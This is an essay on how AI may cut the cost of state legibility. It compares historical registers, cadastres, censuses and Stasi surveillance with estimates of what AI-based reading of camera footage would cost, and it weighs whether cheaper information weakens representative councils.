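# How AI could lower the cost of state legibility, and what past expansions of administrative capacity predict

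## What legibility is and how states built it

Legibility is the degree to which a state can identify, record and compare the people, property and activities under its rule. In a legible society, a tax official who has never visited a village can find out who farms which field there, and a health official can find out how many infants live there and where. Governments gathered this knowledge over several centuries through censuses, land surveys, registers of births and deaths, and fixed surnames. The work took large numbers of surveyors, clerks and informants. Artificial intelligence (AI) now does part of it, such as reading documents and matching names between files, at a much lower cost. Governments might use this cheaper knowledge to control people or to serve them, and earlier expansions of record-keeping offer the longest-running evidence of which they tend to do.

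### Scott's concept

The term "legibility" comes from the political scientist James C. Scott, whose *Seeing Like a State* (1998) began with the question of why states have so often treated nomads, vagrants and other mobile people as enemies. He came to think that attempts to settle them were part of a larger effort to arrange the population so that officials could tax it, conscript it and prevent rebellion. Premodern rulers knew very little about their subjects' wealth, landholdings, whereabouts or even identity. In Scott's account, surnames, standard weights, land maps and official languages each replaced varied local practices with a standard form that central officials could read.

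Whether something is legible depends on who is trying to read it. In a later essay for Cato Unbound, *The Trouble with the View from Above* (2010), Scott describes a small road between the Connecticut towns of Durham and Guilford. People in Durham call it the Guilford Road, people in Guilford call it the Durham Road, and neither name confuses the residents. But several other nearby towns also have a Durham Road, so an ambulance dispatcher who hears only that name can't tell where to send help. State maps call the road Route 77, and an injured driver has good reason to prefer that name because it tells the dispatcher which road to send the ambulance to.

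Scott does not treat legibility as bad in itself, though his best-known examples can suggest otherwise. He writes that an illegible society hinders any effective state intervention, "whether the purpose of that intervention is plunder or public welfare". Rulers who want only some grain and a few conscripts can manage while knowing little about their society, but a government that wants to change how people handle drinking water needs to know much more. The same simplified records that support citizenship and welfare payments could equally support a round-up of an unwanted minority.

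Legibility ends in catastrophe, on his account, when three other conditions accompany it. The full list of four runs as follows:

- the administrative ordering of nature and society, which is to say the simplified records and categories themselves;
- a high-modernist ideology, Scott's name for an overconfident faith that experts can redesign social life on scientific lines;
- an authoritarian state that is willing to use its full coercive power to carry out the design;
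- a civil society too weak to resist, often after war, revolution or economic collapse, and sometimes under colonial rule.

Scott argues that a full-scale disaster needs four things: a state that has made society legible, a high-modernist faith in redesigning society through science, an authoritarian government willing to impose its plans, and a civil society too weak to resist. His cases include Soviet collectivisation, China's Great Leap Forward and the forced resettlement of villagers in Tanzania. These schemes failed partly because they excluded the practical knowledge of the people inside them. He thinks the same ideology could spur reform where planners had to negotiate with organised citizens.

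Scott drew this list from schemes of social engineering that went terribly wrong, so it gives no estimate of how often a state with good records and few checks avoids disaster. A government can also persecute a minority without any plan to redesign society. The ideology seems unnecessary for this more ordinary repression, but the records, the coercive state and the weak opposition still matter.

### Two kinds of state power

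The sociologist Michael Mann (1984) distinguished two kinds of state power in *The autonomous power of the state*, and the distinction helps to place legibility. Despotic power is the range of actions that a ruling elite can take without routine, institutionalised negotiation with groups in society. Infrastructural power is the state's capacity to reach into society and carry out its decisions throughout its territory. Mann illustrates despotic power with the Red Queen, who can shout "off with his head" and be obeyed if the victim is close at hand. In most historical empires, a subject out of the ruler's sight was fairly safe because the state had little infrastructural power. Modern democracies have a lot of infrastructural power but little despotic power. They can tax income at source, which no state could do before about 1850, but their leaders cannot openly kill or expropriate their opponents.

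Crossing the two dimensions gives Mann four ideal types, each with some real states that came near it:

| | Low infrastructural power | High infrastructural power |
|---|---|---|
| **Low despotic power** | Feudal: medieval European states | Bureaucratic: capitalist democracies |
| **High despotic power** | Imperial: Assyria, Persia, Rome | Authoritarian: Nazi Germany, the Soviet Union |

Infrastructural power has grown over the long run, with the help of literacy, coinage, standard weights and measures, and faster communications, while despotic power has risen and fallen with no general trend. Mann concludes that the two are independent in principle, and he points out that none of these techniques belongs to the state alone or necessarily changes its relation to society. But he adds that a state with more infrastructural power, even a democracy, makes more binding rules and so is more likely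 to hold despotic power over individuals and perhaps over marginal minorities.

Legibility is part of infrastructural power. State capacity is a state's ability to carry out its decisions, such as collecting a tax or paying a benefit. Information capacity is the part of it that consists of gathering and using knowledge about the population and territory. To act, a government also needs roads, money and staff who obey. Scott's authoritarian state and weak civil society roughly describe Mann's despotic power, the first from the rulers' side and the second from the subjects'.

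Here, repression means the use of state power to prevent or punish opposition or to persecute a group, and service delivery means its use to provide benefits, protection or public goods. Taxation doesn't fit neatly into either category, because the revenue pays for both police and clinics.

The same record can be used to help people or to repress them. Suppose a district health office keeps a vaccination list with each child's name, date of birth, parents' names, address, and the date of every dose. A nurse uses the list to find children who have missed a dose and walks to their homes. A police officer who wants to arrest a dissident's family can look up the parents' names on the same list and get their address. Keeping the addresses current makes both tasks easier. The two uses differ in who may open the file and what orders that person has.

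### Registers and surnames

Parish priests kept registers of baptisms, marriages and burials, with the date and the names of those involved. In 1538 England's government ordered every parish to keep one. Civil registration moved the task to state officials, who recorded births instead of baptisms and so could cover people outside the established church. France made the change in 1792, and England and Wales in 1837.

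Both kinds of register list events, so if a family moves to the next town, neither town's register shows the move until somebody in the family marries, has a child or dies. To know who lives where today, officials need a population register, a continuously updated list of named residents that also records each move. The constant updating makes it a far heavier commitment than a book of baptisms.

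All these lists depend on telling one person from another. According to Scott, a medieval English tax collector might face a population in which 90 percent of the men shared six Christian names. Most Europeans had no inherited surname until at least the fourteenth century. Locally, they used a father's name, a trade or a nickname as a second name, and these were usually not passed down. When a taxpayer offered no second name, the clerk made one up, and many people on the rolls probably never learned what he had written.

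In 1427 Florence attempted a census, the *catasto*, that would record each subject's name, wealth, residence, landholdings and age. A typical Tuscan identified himself as, for example, Luigi, son of Giovanni, son of Paolo. Because families reused a small number of names, even three generations might not distinguish him from others. A third of households in the city declared some kind of second name, compared with a fifth in the secondary towns and a tenth in the countryside, so second names were less common where the administration was weaker. The project failed because of popular resistance, uncooperative local elites and its cost, and officials returned to their earlier tax system. The poorest and most remote parts of Tuscany did not acquire family names until the seventeenth century.

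In November 1849 Narciso Clavería, the Spanish governor of the Philippines, ordered all Filipinos to take permanent Hispanic surnames from a catalogue, attempting by decree a change that had taken several generations in Europe. Officials gave each town a few pages of the alphabetical list, so whole towns took names beginning with the same letter. The surnames were groundwork for a civil register. Until then, registration had been the clergy's job. Clavería wanted each local official to keep a table with eight columns: first name, surname, age, marital status, occupation, tribute owed, communal labour owed, and exemptions. A ninth column would record changes, for monthly inspection. He forecast a cost of up to 20,000 pesos and extra revenue of 100,000 to 200,000 pesos a year. He was promoting the scheme, so his figures may be optimistic, but they show that he saw the register as a way to raise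 revenue.

To enforce the new names, he told teachers to forbid pupils from using any other name and barred priests and officials from accepting documents that lacked the official one. Even so, many local officials sent in incomplete returns or none. Most of the new registers omitted people's previous names, so officials could no longer easily trace anyone's property and tax history from before 1849. An attempted census in 1872 failed completely. By the twentieth century, though, the great majority of Filipinos had surnames from the catalogue.

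Voting rights and conscription, as well as taxation, sometimes led states to require surnames, because both depended on identifying individuals. In 1787, Austria made Jews adopt surnames as part of their emancipation. Prussia also made emancipation conditional on adopting surnames.

### The cadastre

A cadastre is an official record of land parcels, usually with maps and mainly for taxation. According to *Cadasters and Economic Growth* (D'Arcy, Nistotskaya and Olsson, 2023), it records what the asset is, who holds it, and which rights and duties go with it. The paper's dataset covers 159 countries since the year 1000 and includes cadastres that have only written descriptions, such as one from Novgorod in Russia in 1571. China had comprehensive land records by the year 1000, while Haiti still had no cadastre in 2015.

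Officials needed common units to compare fields in different places. Scott shows that eighteenth-century France lacked them. A *pinte* held 0.93 litres in Paris and 3.33 litres at Précy-sous-Thil. Farmers often measured land by the days of work it took, so a steep, stony field counted for more than a flat one of the same area. The revolutionary government introduced the metre. Ordinary people were still using the old measures in the late 1820s, but the state could insist on the new ones in deeds and tax codes.

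States also had to simplify ownership. A map that links each parcel to one taxpayer cannot represent the old Norwegian farms where each household held a share of the whole farm's value but no particular piece of land. Scott argues that governments generally responded by imposing a form of property that fitted the map.

The Napoleonic cadastre is the best case for seeing how the work went, because the officials in charge described their failures in the introduction to their 1811 handbook, the *Recueil méthodique*. France had introduced a new land tax in 1791, and within months people on all sides were complaining that its burden was uneven. In 1801 the government asked owners to declare their incomes accurately, a method that the handbook describes as often proposed and always found unworkable. So in 1802 the government ordered a survey of 1,800 communes, the smallest units of French local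 government, and planned to estimate the income of all the others by analogy.

To save time and money, surveyors mapped only blocks of land under the same type of cultivation. A ploughed field of thirty *arpents* (an old land measure) owned by ten people appeared on the plan as a single shape. The work was still slow. Trained surveyors were so scarce that the government opened free courses in practical geometry, and the finance minister had to commission instruments from six Paris makers and advance the surveyors the money to buy them. After two years the 1,800 communes were still unfinished. When the prefects, who governed the departments, applied the results to the remaining communes, they all warned the minister that using the figures would make the tax more unequal. The ministry dropped the extrapolation and kept surveying by blocks, in more than 10,000 communes according to Baptiste,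 a map specialist at the French culture ministry.

The block maps could show what a whole commune was able to pay, but not how to divide the tax among its residents, and inequality between residents caused the most complaint. So officials went back to the owners and this time asked only for the area of their land. Few replied, nearly all the replies were inaccurate, and everywhere the declared areas added up to much less than the surveyors had measured. Some tax directors then took their staff from house to house, helped people fill in the declarations and paid knowledgeable locals to point out who held which land.

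The resulting lists were imperfect, but they exposed that some owners had been paying a third or even half of their income in land tax, while others in the same commune had been paying a fiftieth or a hundredth. Under the new rolls, everyone paid between an eighth and a tenth. The officials had an interest in advertising that result, though they had local mayors check and sign the figures.

A law of 15 September 1807 ordered a survey of every parcel in France. *L'établissement du cadastre en Indre-et-Loire* (Archives départementales d'Indre-et-Loire, 2007) uses one department's documents to trace the procedure. In each commune, a surveyor first walked the boundary with the mayors from both sides and a resident of each commune who knew the ground. At Artannes in 1819, the neighbouring mayor wanted to move the line to a road, which would have taken six dwellings from Artannes. The prefect ruled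 in Artannes's favour four years later.

The surveyor then began triangulation. He measured one baseline on the ground, as long as possible, and used geometry to calculate other distances from it, usually with the church steeple as the origin of the coordinates. After that, he measured the parcels with the owners present. A parcel was a piece of land in one locality with one type of cultivation and one owner, and each was given a number. In the office, staff calculated the area of every parcel by dividing it into pencilled triangles on the plan, as the chapter of the official rules called *Calculs des contenances* prescribed. Valuers graded the soil and estimated each parcel's net yield.

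From these facts the tax administration made two registers. The *état de sections* listed parcels by number, with the place name, owner, type of land and taxable income of each. The *matrice cadastrale* listed owners alphabetically by surname, with all the parcels each person held in the commune. Grouping the parcels by owner made individual tax bills possible. But each *matrice* covered only one commune, so an owner with fields in three communes appeared in three separate books.

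The original plan for the French cadastre allowed eight years to survey more than a hundred million parcels, according to Le Monde's *La naissance du cadastre en 1807* (2007), and surveyors reached the last of them in 1850. In the department of Isère, the work ran from 1808 to 1838, according to the Archives départementales de l'Isère. By then the early maps were out of date. The Archives d'Orléans Métropole explain that the government had made no provision for redrawing the maps, and clerks recorded changes of ownership only in the registers.

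### The statistical bureau

A statistical bureau collects answers about individual people, farms or firms and publishes totals. Rulers wanted such totals long before they had the staff to produce them. In 1686 the Marquis de Vauban proposed an annual census to Louis XIV, so that the king could review the state of the realm from his office in an hour. The United States has held a national census every ten years since 1790, and Britain began regular censuses in 1801.

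In a modern census, enumerators visit or contact every household and collect answers that refer to a single date, so that people who move house aren't counted twice. Staff at a central office then code, sort and add up the forms, which could take years until punch-card machines sped up the work in the late nineteenth century. The census bureau then prints the tables.

Scott describes the process in three steps. Officials create common units or codes, clerks assign each case to one of them, and then they add up the cases. The first step involves the most judgement. A person's working life may change from day to day, but official statistics count them as either "gainfully employed" or not, and somebody has to decide where the line falls. The questions a bureau asks also depend on its government's aims. In the nineteenth century, Prussia took a close interest in the age and sex of people who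 entered or left the country, but very little in their religion or race, because it was looking for draft dodgers.

Combining records can produce knowledge that nobody had before. A table of cases from across a city can show how tuberculosis varies by income and district, which no doctor could learn from their own patients alone. Scott's more recent example is the US Centers for Disease Control, which identified Legionnaires' disease by pooling reports from a network of hospitals.

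### Totals and named persons

A state can know how many people live in a district without knowing who they are. Three terms describe how detailed population data are. Macrodata are tables for large areas, such as provinces. Mesodata are tables for very small areas, such as a single street or block. Microdata are records of named individuals.

With macrodata, a government can decide how many doses of vaccine to buy, how much grain to expect or how large a tax quota to set for a province. It needs microdata to find the child who missed a dose, pay a particular widow her pension or arrest a particular man, so both services and repression aimed at individuals depend on it. A state that cannot identify individuals can still be brutal, but it has to target whole groups. Tsarist Russia collected its "soul tax" from entire communities, Scott notes, and usually punished them collectively when the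 money fell short. The French crown billeted troops on towns to extract revenue and often ruined them.

Anyone with a complete list of names can count them, but nobody can recover the names from the total. French officials had the same problem with land when they tried to divide a thirty-arpent block among ten owners, and they ended up surveying the country again.

A census complicates this, because a bureau that publishes only totals may still hold the forms. In 1801 Britain's census office received only numbers from each parish, but from 1841 the returns named every person in the household. Although the published tables looked much the same, the office now held microdata, and only rules about who could read the forms kept them from being used as a list of persons. Mesodata weaken this protection further, since a table for a small enough area is almost as specific as an address. In May 1941,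 under German occupation, Amsterdam's statistics office produced a map on which each dot stood for ten Jewish residents, which showed which districts to search without naming anyone.

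## Which costs of seeing AI lowers

The French land survey required six kinds of work, each with its own cost: measuring the fields (collecting), grading the soil (standardising), grouping parcels by owner (linking), finding out who paid too little (reading), having mayors confirm the figures (checking) and sending out bills (acting). A state that wants to use knowledge about its people needs all six in some form. If one of them becomes nearly free, the whole process can still go no faster than the slowest of the others.

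### Six kinds of work

AI helps least with collecting information. Records come from cameras, phones and forms, and somebody has to install the cameras or persuade people to fill in the forms. Much of this collection had become cheap before language models existed. *Artificial intelligence and the state* (Törnberg, Söderström and colleagues, 2025) contrasts surveys, which happen at intervals and need people to take part, with phones and online platforms, which record behaviour continuously and often without their users' awareness. AI affects collecting mainly by giving governments a reason to do more of it, since records are of little use if no official has time to read them. In early 2025 the US government reportedly used AI to review the social media accounts of student visa holders, in an effort known as "Catch and Revoke". It then sought to expand the collection, according to Privacy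 International's *Artificial Intelligence Agencies* (2026).

Language models have made it much cheaper to standardise records. Clavería's register depended on local officials all filling in the same columns. A language model can take a letter, a scanned deed and a typed form, each laid out differently, and copy the relevant facts into one table. Governments hold large amounts of data on health, schooling, tax and travel, often in formats that nobody can analyse, and Törnberg and colleagues expect a wave of digitisation to feed future AI systems. That digitisation may come slowly. Törnberg and colleagues cite Reutter's 2022 study of the Norwegian tax administration, where legal rules, organisational structures and existing data systems all made AI hard to introduce.

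Linking means deciding whether two entries concern the same person. If both carry the same identity number, a clerk can tell at once. Otherwise, the clerk has to compare names, addresses and dates, which can be very unreliable, as Florence's reused first names show. Models can now compare faces, misspelt names and differently written addresses. Some US police forces use a facial recognition system with more than 30 billion faces, which, according to Törnberg and colleagues, identifies people in photographs within seconds.

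Making records easier to link also weakens the protection people get when an office deletes names from a file. The remaining details, such as an occupation, a town and a way of writing, may fit only one person. That person was protected partly by the time an investigator would have needed to read everything and find the match. But AI doesn't give an official permission to open both files. A wrong match also puts one person's debts or offences on someone else's record.

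AI lowers the cost of reading the most. Before language models, an official who wanted to know what thousands of visa holders had posted needed staff to read their accounts, in many languages. Software could search for keywords but missed most of the meaning. Privacy International concludes that intelligence agencies can now probably use AI to analyse sentiment, map relationships, predict movements and pick out targets. Because the agencies operate in secret, it relied on leaked documents, procurement notices and officials' public remarks. These sources are fairly good evidence that agencies have such tools, but poor evidence of how well the tools work.

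AI makes it easier to recheck a doubtful case, since a second model can review it for very little money, but harder to find out why the first model reached its answer. With an ordinary rule, an official can point to the condition that a claimant failed to meet. A neural network's answer comes from millions or even trillions of numerical weights, and Törnberg and colleagues think it is often impossible to say how it arose. They recount how Amazon trained a system on past job applications and discovered only years later that it was rejecting women, although the company had removed applicants' gender from the data. This opacity is a further problem for public offices, because many countries legally require them to justify their decisions.

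Acting has become cheaper for the state when it only has to send a message or change a database. For example, a Danish system reads licence plates and fines drivers whose vehicles break local emission rules. Törnberg and colleagues cite it as an example of surveillance too mundane to attract much controversy. An official can also cancel a student's visa with a few keystrokes, but removing the student from the country still requires officers, a place of detention and a seat on a plane. Similarly, a health service that has found an unvaccinated child still needs a nurse to give the vaccine.

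### Less to standardise first

The officials Scott describes had to define units and categories before they could count anything. Törnberg and colleagues' strongest claim is that AI makes much of this preparation unnecessary, because a state can look for patterns in raw data and derive categories from them.

Their argument depends on how the two methods work. A statistician needs data arranged in columns of variables, such as age, income or occupation, with a row for each person, and tests a hypothesis about how the variables relate. A neural network can start from images, text, video or sensor readings, which it passes through layers of simple computing units joined by connections of differing strength. During training, the network produces an answer, software compares it with the correct one, and a procedure called backpropagation adjusts the strengths to reduce the error. After many rounds,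 the early layers respond to simple features, such as edges in a picture, and later ones to combinations, such as a face, without anyone having to define what a face is.

The paper uses this to derive three shifts in how states govern: from variables to patterns, from rules to associations, and from surveys to sensors. For example, a city pilot chose which restaurants to inspect by looking for patterns in residents' online searches about food poisoning symptoms. The usual approach is to set food safety procedures in advance, but the pilot's inspectors didn't first have to define what makes a restaurant risky. The paper presents the shifts as hypotheses about ideal types and predicts that statistics and AI will continue to coexist.

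The claim seems right about finding things but weaker about acting on them. A model might sort aerial photographs of farmland into groups that no valuer had named, and those groups might predict yields better than the old soil grades did. But the tax office still has to bill a named owner for a defined parcel at a published rate, and an aerial photograph, like France's early block maps, doesn't show who owns which strip.

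Training data can also reintroduce categories. Amazon trained its system on examples of successful applicants from its own past hiring. A network that predicts which restaurants break the rules needs records of past inspections, in which inspectors decided what counted as a breach. An office that skips the questionnaire can therefore still inherit the categories used by whoever labelled the examples.

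Törnberg and colleagues worry most about AI's effect on political argument. People can dispute a census category because it has a name and a definition. If a model treats a group badly because of a combination of features that stands in for race, the system may contain no category to object to, and anti-discrimination law may not cover the treatment. They conclude that AI uproots the foundation of politics. That goes too far, because researchers can still compare how a system treats different groups, and citizens can object to the results. But the comparison requires a record of who belongs to which group, so even critics of pattern-based government depend on some of the old fixed categories.

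### What counting and watching used to cost

Earlier machines also lowered the cost of some of this work. By 1870, clerks at the US Census Office could no longer tabulate the returns effectively by hand, according to the Census Bureau's *Tabulation and Processing*. In 1888 the office held a competition to find a faster method, and Herman Hollerith, a former employee, won it with punched cards. One clerk punched holes in a card to record the answers on a census form, and a second placed the card in a reader. Metal pins passed through the holes into small wells of mercury, completing an electrical circuit that advanced the counting dials.

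The trial used 1880 census returns from four areas of St Louis. The Census Bureau's *The Hollerith Machine* reports that Hollerith took 72.5 hours to capture the data, while his two rivals took 100.5 and 144.5. He then took 5.5 hours to prepare the data for tabulation, while they took 44.5 and 55.5. His system was at most twice as fast at capturing the data, but eight to ten times as fast at preparing it. In regular use, a clerk could punch about 500 cards a day, while an experienced operator could run 80 a minute through the tabulator. At those rates, punching one card for each of about 63 million people would have taken about 126,000 working days, and a single pass through the tabulators would have taken about 1,600.

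WETA's *The First Electric Census, Brought to You by the Hollerith Tabulator* (2024) reports that estimates of the time saved on the 1890 census range from a month and a half to three years, and puts the fall in processing costs at $5 million. Smithsonian Magazine's *Herman Hollerith's Tabulating Machine* reports an expert forecast that tabulation would have taken 13 years without the machines. Because these estimates vary so widely, the stopwatch figures from the trial are a safer guide. They also show that faster tabulation did not speed up the step before it, in which clerks had to read every form and decide which holes to punch. A language model can now do that reading and deciding.

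The East German secret police, the Stasi, relied on people to do its reading and listening. By 1988 it had 91,015 full-time employees and 189,000 unofficial collaborators, according to the Stasi records agency BStU. There was one informant for every 89 East Germans, according to the archive's Stasi-Mediathek. With employees included, the ratio was about one in 60. Not all the employees did surveillance work, since the payroll included a guard regiment and kitchen staff.

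In the rural district of Perleberg, eighteen Stasi operational officers and roughly 600 informants monitored about 90,000 people, as Gary Bruce shows in *The Stasi at Home and Abroad* (2014). In 1987 the officers held 2,787 meetings with informants, who wrote more than 5,000 reports. That is about 155 meetings and 280 reports per officer, not counting the work of comparing the reports or acting on them. Superiors promoted officers partly on how many meetings they held, so some of the activity was for show. In the regime's last years, at least 40 percent of the district's monitoring operations began with opened mail or with tips from people who were not registered informants, such as headteachers and factory managers.

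The Stasi could spend longer checking a tip than collecting it. In the 1950s, a 70-year-old man in the district of Gransee told the Stasi that his cleaning lady was a Western spy. Officers investigated for a year before they worked out that he was taking revenge on her for refusing a physical relationship with him.

Labour eventually constrained the Stasi, but only after the ministry had built one of the densest surveillance networks ever known. Jens Gieseke, in *Anatomie der Staatssicherheit*, calculates that its full-time staff grew by 122.9 percent between 1968 and 1982, mostly during years of international détente, when more Western visitors, diplomats and journalists were arriving. In January 1983 the minister, Erich Mielke, ordered a halt to growth, citing the country's economic difficulties and the small generation of young people coming up. Annual growth fell from about 4 percent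 to under 2 percent, and it stopped only in 1987.

Informants also harmed society in ways that no ministry budget recorded. Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch (2019), in *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance*, compared places on either side of the borders between Stasi districts, whose offices recruited informants with different intensity. After reunification, people trusted strangers less and earned 84 euros a month less where spying had been one standard deviation denser, a difference of more than a third of the average density. Software that reads messages doesn't require neighbours to inform on each other, so it might spare a society some of this damage. The East German data can't show whether it would, because people may also grow wary of one another when they know that a machine is reading their messages.

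The best figures for the cost of following one person come from *Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance* (Bankston and Soltani, 2014). The paper estimates what different methods would cost federal agents, based on a US case in which police had tracked a suspect's car for 28 days.

| Method | Cost per hour | Total for 28 days |
|---|---|---|
| Five agents in five cars | $275 | $184,800 |
| Two agents in one car, following a radio beeper | $105.30 | $70,760 |
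| GPS device attached to the car | $0.36 | $240 |
| Phone location from the most expensive carrier | $4.17 | $2,800 |
| Phone location from the cheapest carrier | $0.04 | $30 |

In the model, an agent cost about $50 an hour. The radio beeper cut the team from five agents to two, but those two still had to stay on duty day and night. With GPS, two agents spent an hour installing the device and an hour removing it, and the only other cost was a $40 monthly fee. This made GPS about 770 times cheaper than using five cars.

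Bankston and Soltani left out the cost of equipment and, more importantly here, the cost of reviewing the data afterwards. Leaving out review hardly matters for one suspect, since a detective can look through a month of journeys in an afternoon, but for a million people it would have been by far the largest cost. So by 2014 technology had already made it cheap to collect data on someone's movements, and the main expense left was paying people to review it.

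### Reading every camera in America

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *The most important question nobody's asking about AI* (2026), estimated what it would cost to replace that reader. He was writing in March 2026 about a dispute between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic, and he wanted to show that mass surveillance was becoming affordable. His figure is for processing the pictures from all of the roughly 100 million surveillance cameras in the United States. AI companies charge by the token, a small unit of text or image, and he took a price of 10 cents per million tokens for a fairly good open-source model that can interpret pictures. The calculation goes as follows:

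1. One frame every ten seconds is 8,640 frames a day, or about 3.15 million a year, from each camera.
2. At 1,000 tokens a frame, each camera produces about 3.15 billion tokens a year.
3. At $0.10 per million tokens, reading one camera costs about $315 a year.
4. For 100 million cameras, the bill is about $31.5 billion a year, which Patel rounds to $30 billion.

This is 3.6 cents per camera per hour. In Bankston and Soltani's table, the cheapest phone company charged police about the same to track one phone. An agent costs about 1,400 times as much per hour, but the practical saving is smaller because a guard earns less than a federal agent and can watch several screens at once.

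One frame every ten seconds may be too few. In that time a pedestrian walks about 14 metres and a car at 50 kilometres an hour travels nearly 140, so a car could pass the camera without appearing in any frame. One frame a minute would be enough to watch a queue or count parked cars. The cost is proportional to the frame rate.

Patel also assumes that a given level of AI ability becomes ten times cheaper every year. The research group Epoch AI estimated a faster fall in price, about 13-fold a year, in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026). The table applies both rates for two years.

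| Frames read from each camera | At Patel's price | Two years later, falling tenfold a year | Two years later, falling 13-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| One a second | $315 billion | $3.2 billion | $1.9 billion |
| One every 10 seconds | $31.5 billion | $315 million | $187 million |
| One a minute | $5.3 billion | $53 million | $31 million |

If the price falls tenfold each year, a government that wants ten times as many frames can get them for the same total price by waiting one more year. But Epoch AI measured the cost of reaching a given score on benchmarks, which are standard tests, not the cost of interpreting video from a dirty lens at night, which could fall more slowly. If the price halved each year, Patel's version would still cost $7.9 billion after two years.

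A government that wants to watch a particular target, rather than the whole country, does not need to wait for the price to fall. At the March 2026 price, a police force could analyze footage from 1,000 cameras along the route of a demonstration, at one frame a second for a whole day, for $8,640.

### Who deals with the alarms

A model that describes 315 trillion frames a year will make mistakes. If it wrongly reported something suspicious in only one frame per million, which would be an impressive record, each camera would produce about three false alarms a year. Across 100 million cameras, that is about 315 million false alarms. If a person needs five minutes to check each one, checking them all takes 26.3 million hours, or about 14,600 full-time staff working 1,800 hours a year.

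The number of checkers needed depends heavily on the error rate, which is an assumption. The government would need 146,000 checkers if one frame in 100,000 set off a false alarm, and 1,460 if one in ten million did. False alarms also tend to come in clusters. A shop mannequin that looks like a man with a gun could set off an alarm every ten seconds until somebody moves it, so software that grouped repeated alarms from the same camera would save a lot of labour.

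At Bankston and Soltani's rate of $50 an hour, the 14,600 checkers would cost about $1.3 billion a year, or 4% of the $31.5 billion reading bill. If prices fell tenfold a year for two years, the reading bill would drop to $315 million, and the checkers would cost about four times that much. As with Hollerith's cards, most of the expense would shift to the work that still needs people.

The figure of 14,600 is low compared with the Stasi's staffing. At East Germany's proportions, the United States, with some 340 million people, would have about 1.8 million full-time secret police and 3.8 million informants. The comparison makes the cameras look somewhat more capable than they are, since they watch streets and shops, while informants reported private conversations.

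Checkers could easily miss the true alarms among the false ones. If one frame in 100 million shows something officials want to know about, and the model catches every case, it would raise about 3 million true alarms a year and 315 million false ones. A checker would have to look at about a hundred alarms to find one that mattered. People doing such work get bored and start to click "dismiss". If they instead started to accept alarms without checking them, the people in the pictures would bear the consequences of the model's mistakes.

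A government could also use AI to check the alarms. Suppose a second model reviews 100 frames from around each alarm, at fifty times the first model's price. Each review costs 50 cents, and all of them together cost about $158 million a year. If the second model rejects 99 percent of the false alarms, about 3 million remain, which 146 people can check. This works only to the extent that the two models make different mistakes. Two models trained on similar pictures may both flag a gun in the mannequin's hand. The second model will also reject some true alarms, and nobody will notice because no person reviews them.

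Patel priced only the images that go into the model, not the notes it writes about each frame. The government would also have to buy, demand or seize access to the cameras, which belong to many different shops, households, landlords and public bodies, and many of them may not be connected to any network. Storing one year of pictures would take about 16 billion gigabytes, assuming 50 kilobytes a frame. To learn who is in a picture, officials would also need a collection of faces already matched to names.

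Officers then have to respond to the alarms. If each of the 3 million true alarms takes two officers two hours, those alone require about 7,000 full-time officers, and cheaper tokens don't reduce that number.

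## The view that rulers who can see need less consent

A ruler who can't find out what people produce has to ask them, and they can demand something in return for the information. If representative government grew partly out of that exchange, technology that lets a ruler observe incomes directly removes one of the reasons for it. Ahmed and Stasavage (2020) argued in *Origins of Early Democracy* that councils were more likely to emerge where rulers lacked the information to raise revenue without them. Stasavage (2020) built a history of democracy since antiquity partly on the same idea in *The Decline and Rise of Democracy*.

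### The argument step by step

Stasavage uses "early democracy" for any system in which a ruler governs jointly with a council or assembly whose members don't depend on the ruler's favour. Such a system needs no elections, and in some societies only a few people took part. In 1636 a French missionary compared the central council of the Huron, in North America, to France's Estates General, which had not met for over twenty years and would not meet again until 1789.

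The argument about information has four steps:

1. Rulers need revenue, whether in money, grain or labour.
2. They often can't see what people produce. If they ask for too little, they lose revenue, and if they ask for too much, people rebel or leave.
3. Members of a council know what their communities produce. They supply that information and help to govern, and in return they get a say in decisions.
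4. A bureaucracy can measure output instead. The ruler chooses the officials and can dismiss them, so they have no independent claim to a share of power.

Rulers therefore have less reason to keep a council when measurement gets easier. Measuring a population's output used to require writing, enough geometry to survey fields, and knowledge of soils, which is why Stasavage thinks the advance of civilisation often made autocracy work better.

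Suppose, for example, that a village's surplus, after food and seed, is 50 in a good year and 10 in a bad one, and that both are equally likely. A ruler who can't tell the years apart can safely demand only 10. If a council reports each harvest truthfully, on condition that the village keeps half the surplus, the ruler collects 15 a year on average. A ruler who surveys every harvest can take the whole surplus, which averages 30.

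| | Ruler's take in a good year | Ruler's take in a bad year | Ruler's average | Village keeps on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed demand | 10 | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Council | 25 | 5 | 15 | 15 |
| Survey | 50 | 10 | 30 minus the cost of the survey | 0 |

The ruler prefers the council to a fixed demand, but drops it once a survey costs less than 15.

The council has a reason to lie, since in a good year it could report 10, pay 5 and keep 45. The villagers also pay more on average than they would under a fixed demand. They would accept this only if lower payments in bad years, or some control over how the ruler spends the money, made up for the difference. So the ruler has to offer a real share in decisions to get honest reports.

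A council might also survive a cheap survey by accepting a smaller share of the surplus. If the survey costs 10, the ruler can get 20 without the council, and the council can match that by giving the ruler two-thirds of the surplus instead of half. If the survey is free, the ruler can get the whole surplus alone, and the council has nothing left to offer. A council could therefore lose most of its influence well before anyone abolishes it.

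Now suppose the harvest is steadier, at 35 or 25, with the same average of 30. The ruler can safely demand 25 every year. That is more than the council would bring in, so the ruler never calls one. Councils should therefore be more common where output is harder to guess, and Ahmed and Stasavage tested this prediction.

### Uneven land and councils

The study used the Standard Cross-Cultural Sample, a set of 186 mostly preindustrial societies that anthropologists have described using the same categories. About 60 percent of the societies in the main comparison had a council, either in the local community or alongside a central ruler.

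The measure of how hard it was to guess output is based on estimates of how many calories a hectare could yield in a year, on a grid of cells about nine kilometres wide at the equator. It is the variation in those estimates across nine cells. Where potential yields vary widely, an outsider who knows one village's harvest can infer little about the next one's. The estimates describe what the land could grow rather than what people planted, so a ruler's policies could not have affected them.

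Societies on more uneven land were more likely to have councils. Ahmed and Stasavage's *Origins of Early Democracy Appendix* estimates that, after accounting for region and geography, doubling the variation in the land was associated with a rise of about four percentage points in the chance of having a council. This effect is modest and leaves most of the difference between societies unexplained.

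The relationship held when Ahmed and Stasavage accounted for food sharing in the 75 or so societies with the necessary data. They checked this because people on uneven land may share food and so learn to cooperate, which could produce councils without any tax problem. The relationship also appeared when they looked only at the change in variation that came from crops crossing the Atlantic after 1500. When they accounted for each society's principal crop, the estimate fell only slightly, but the sample shrank from 158 societies to 128 and they could no longer rule out an effect of zero.

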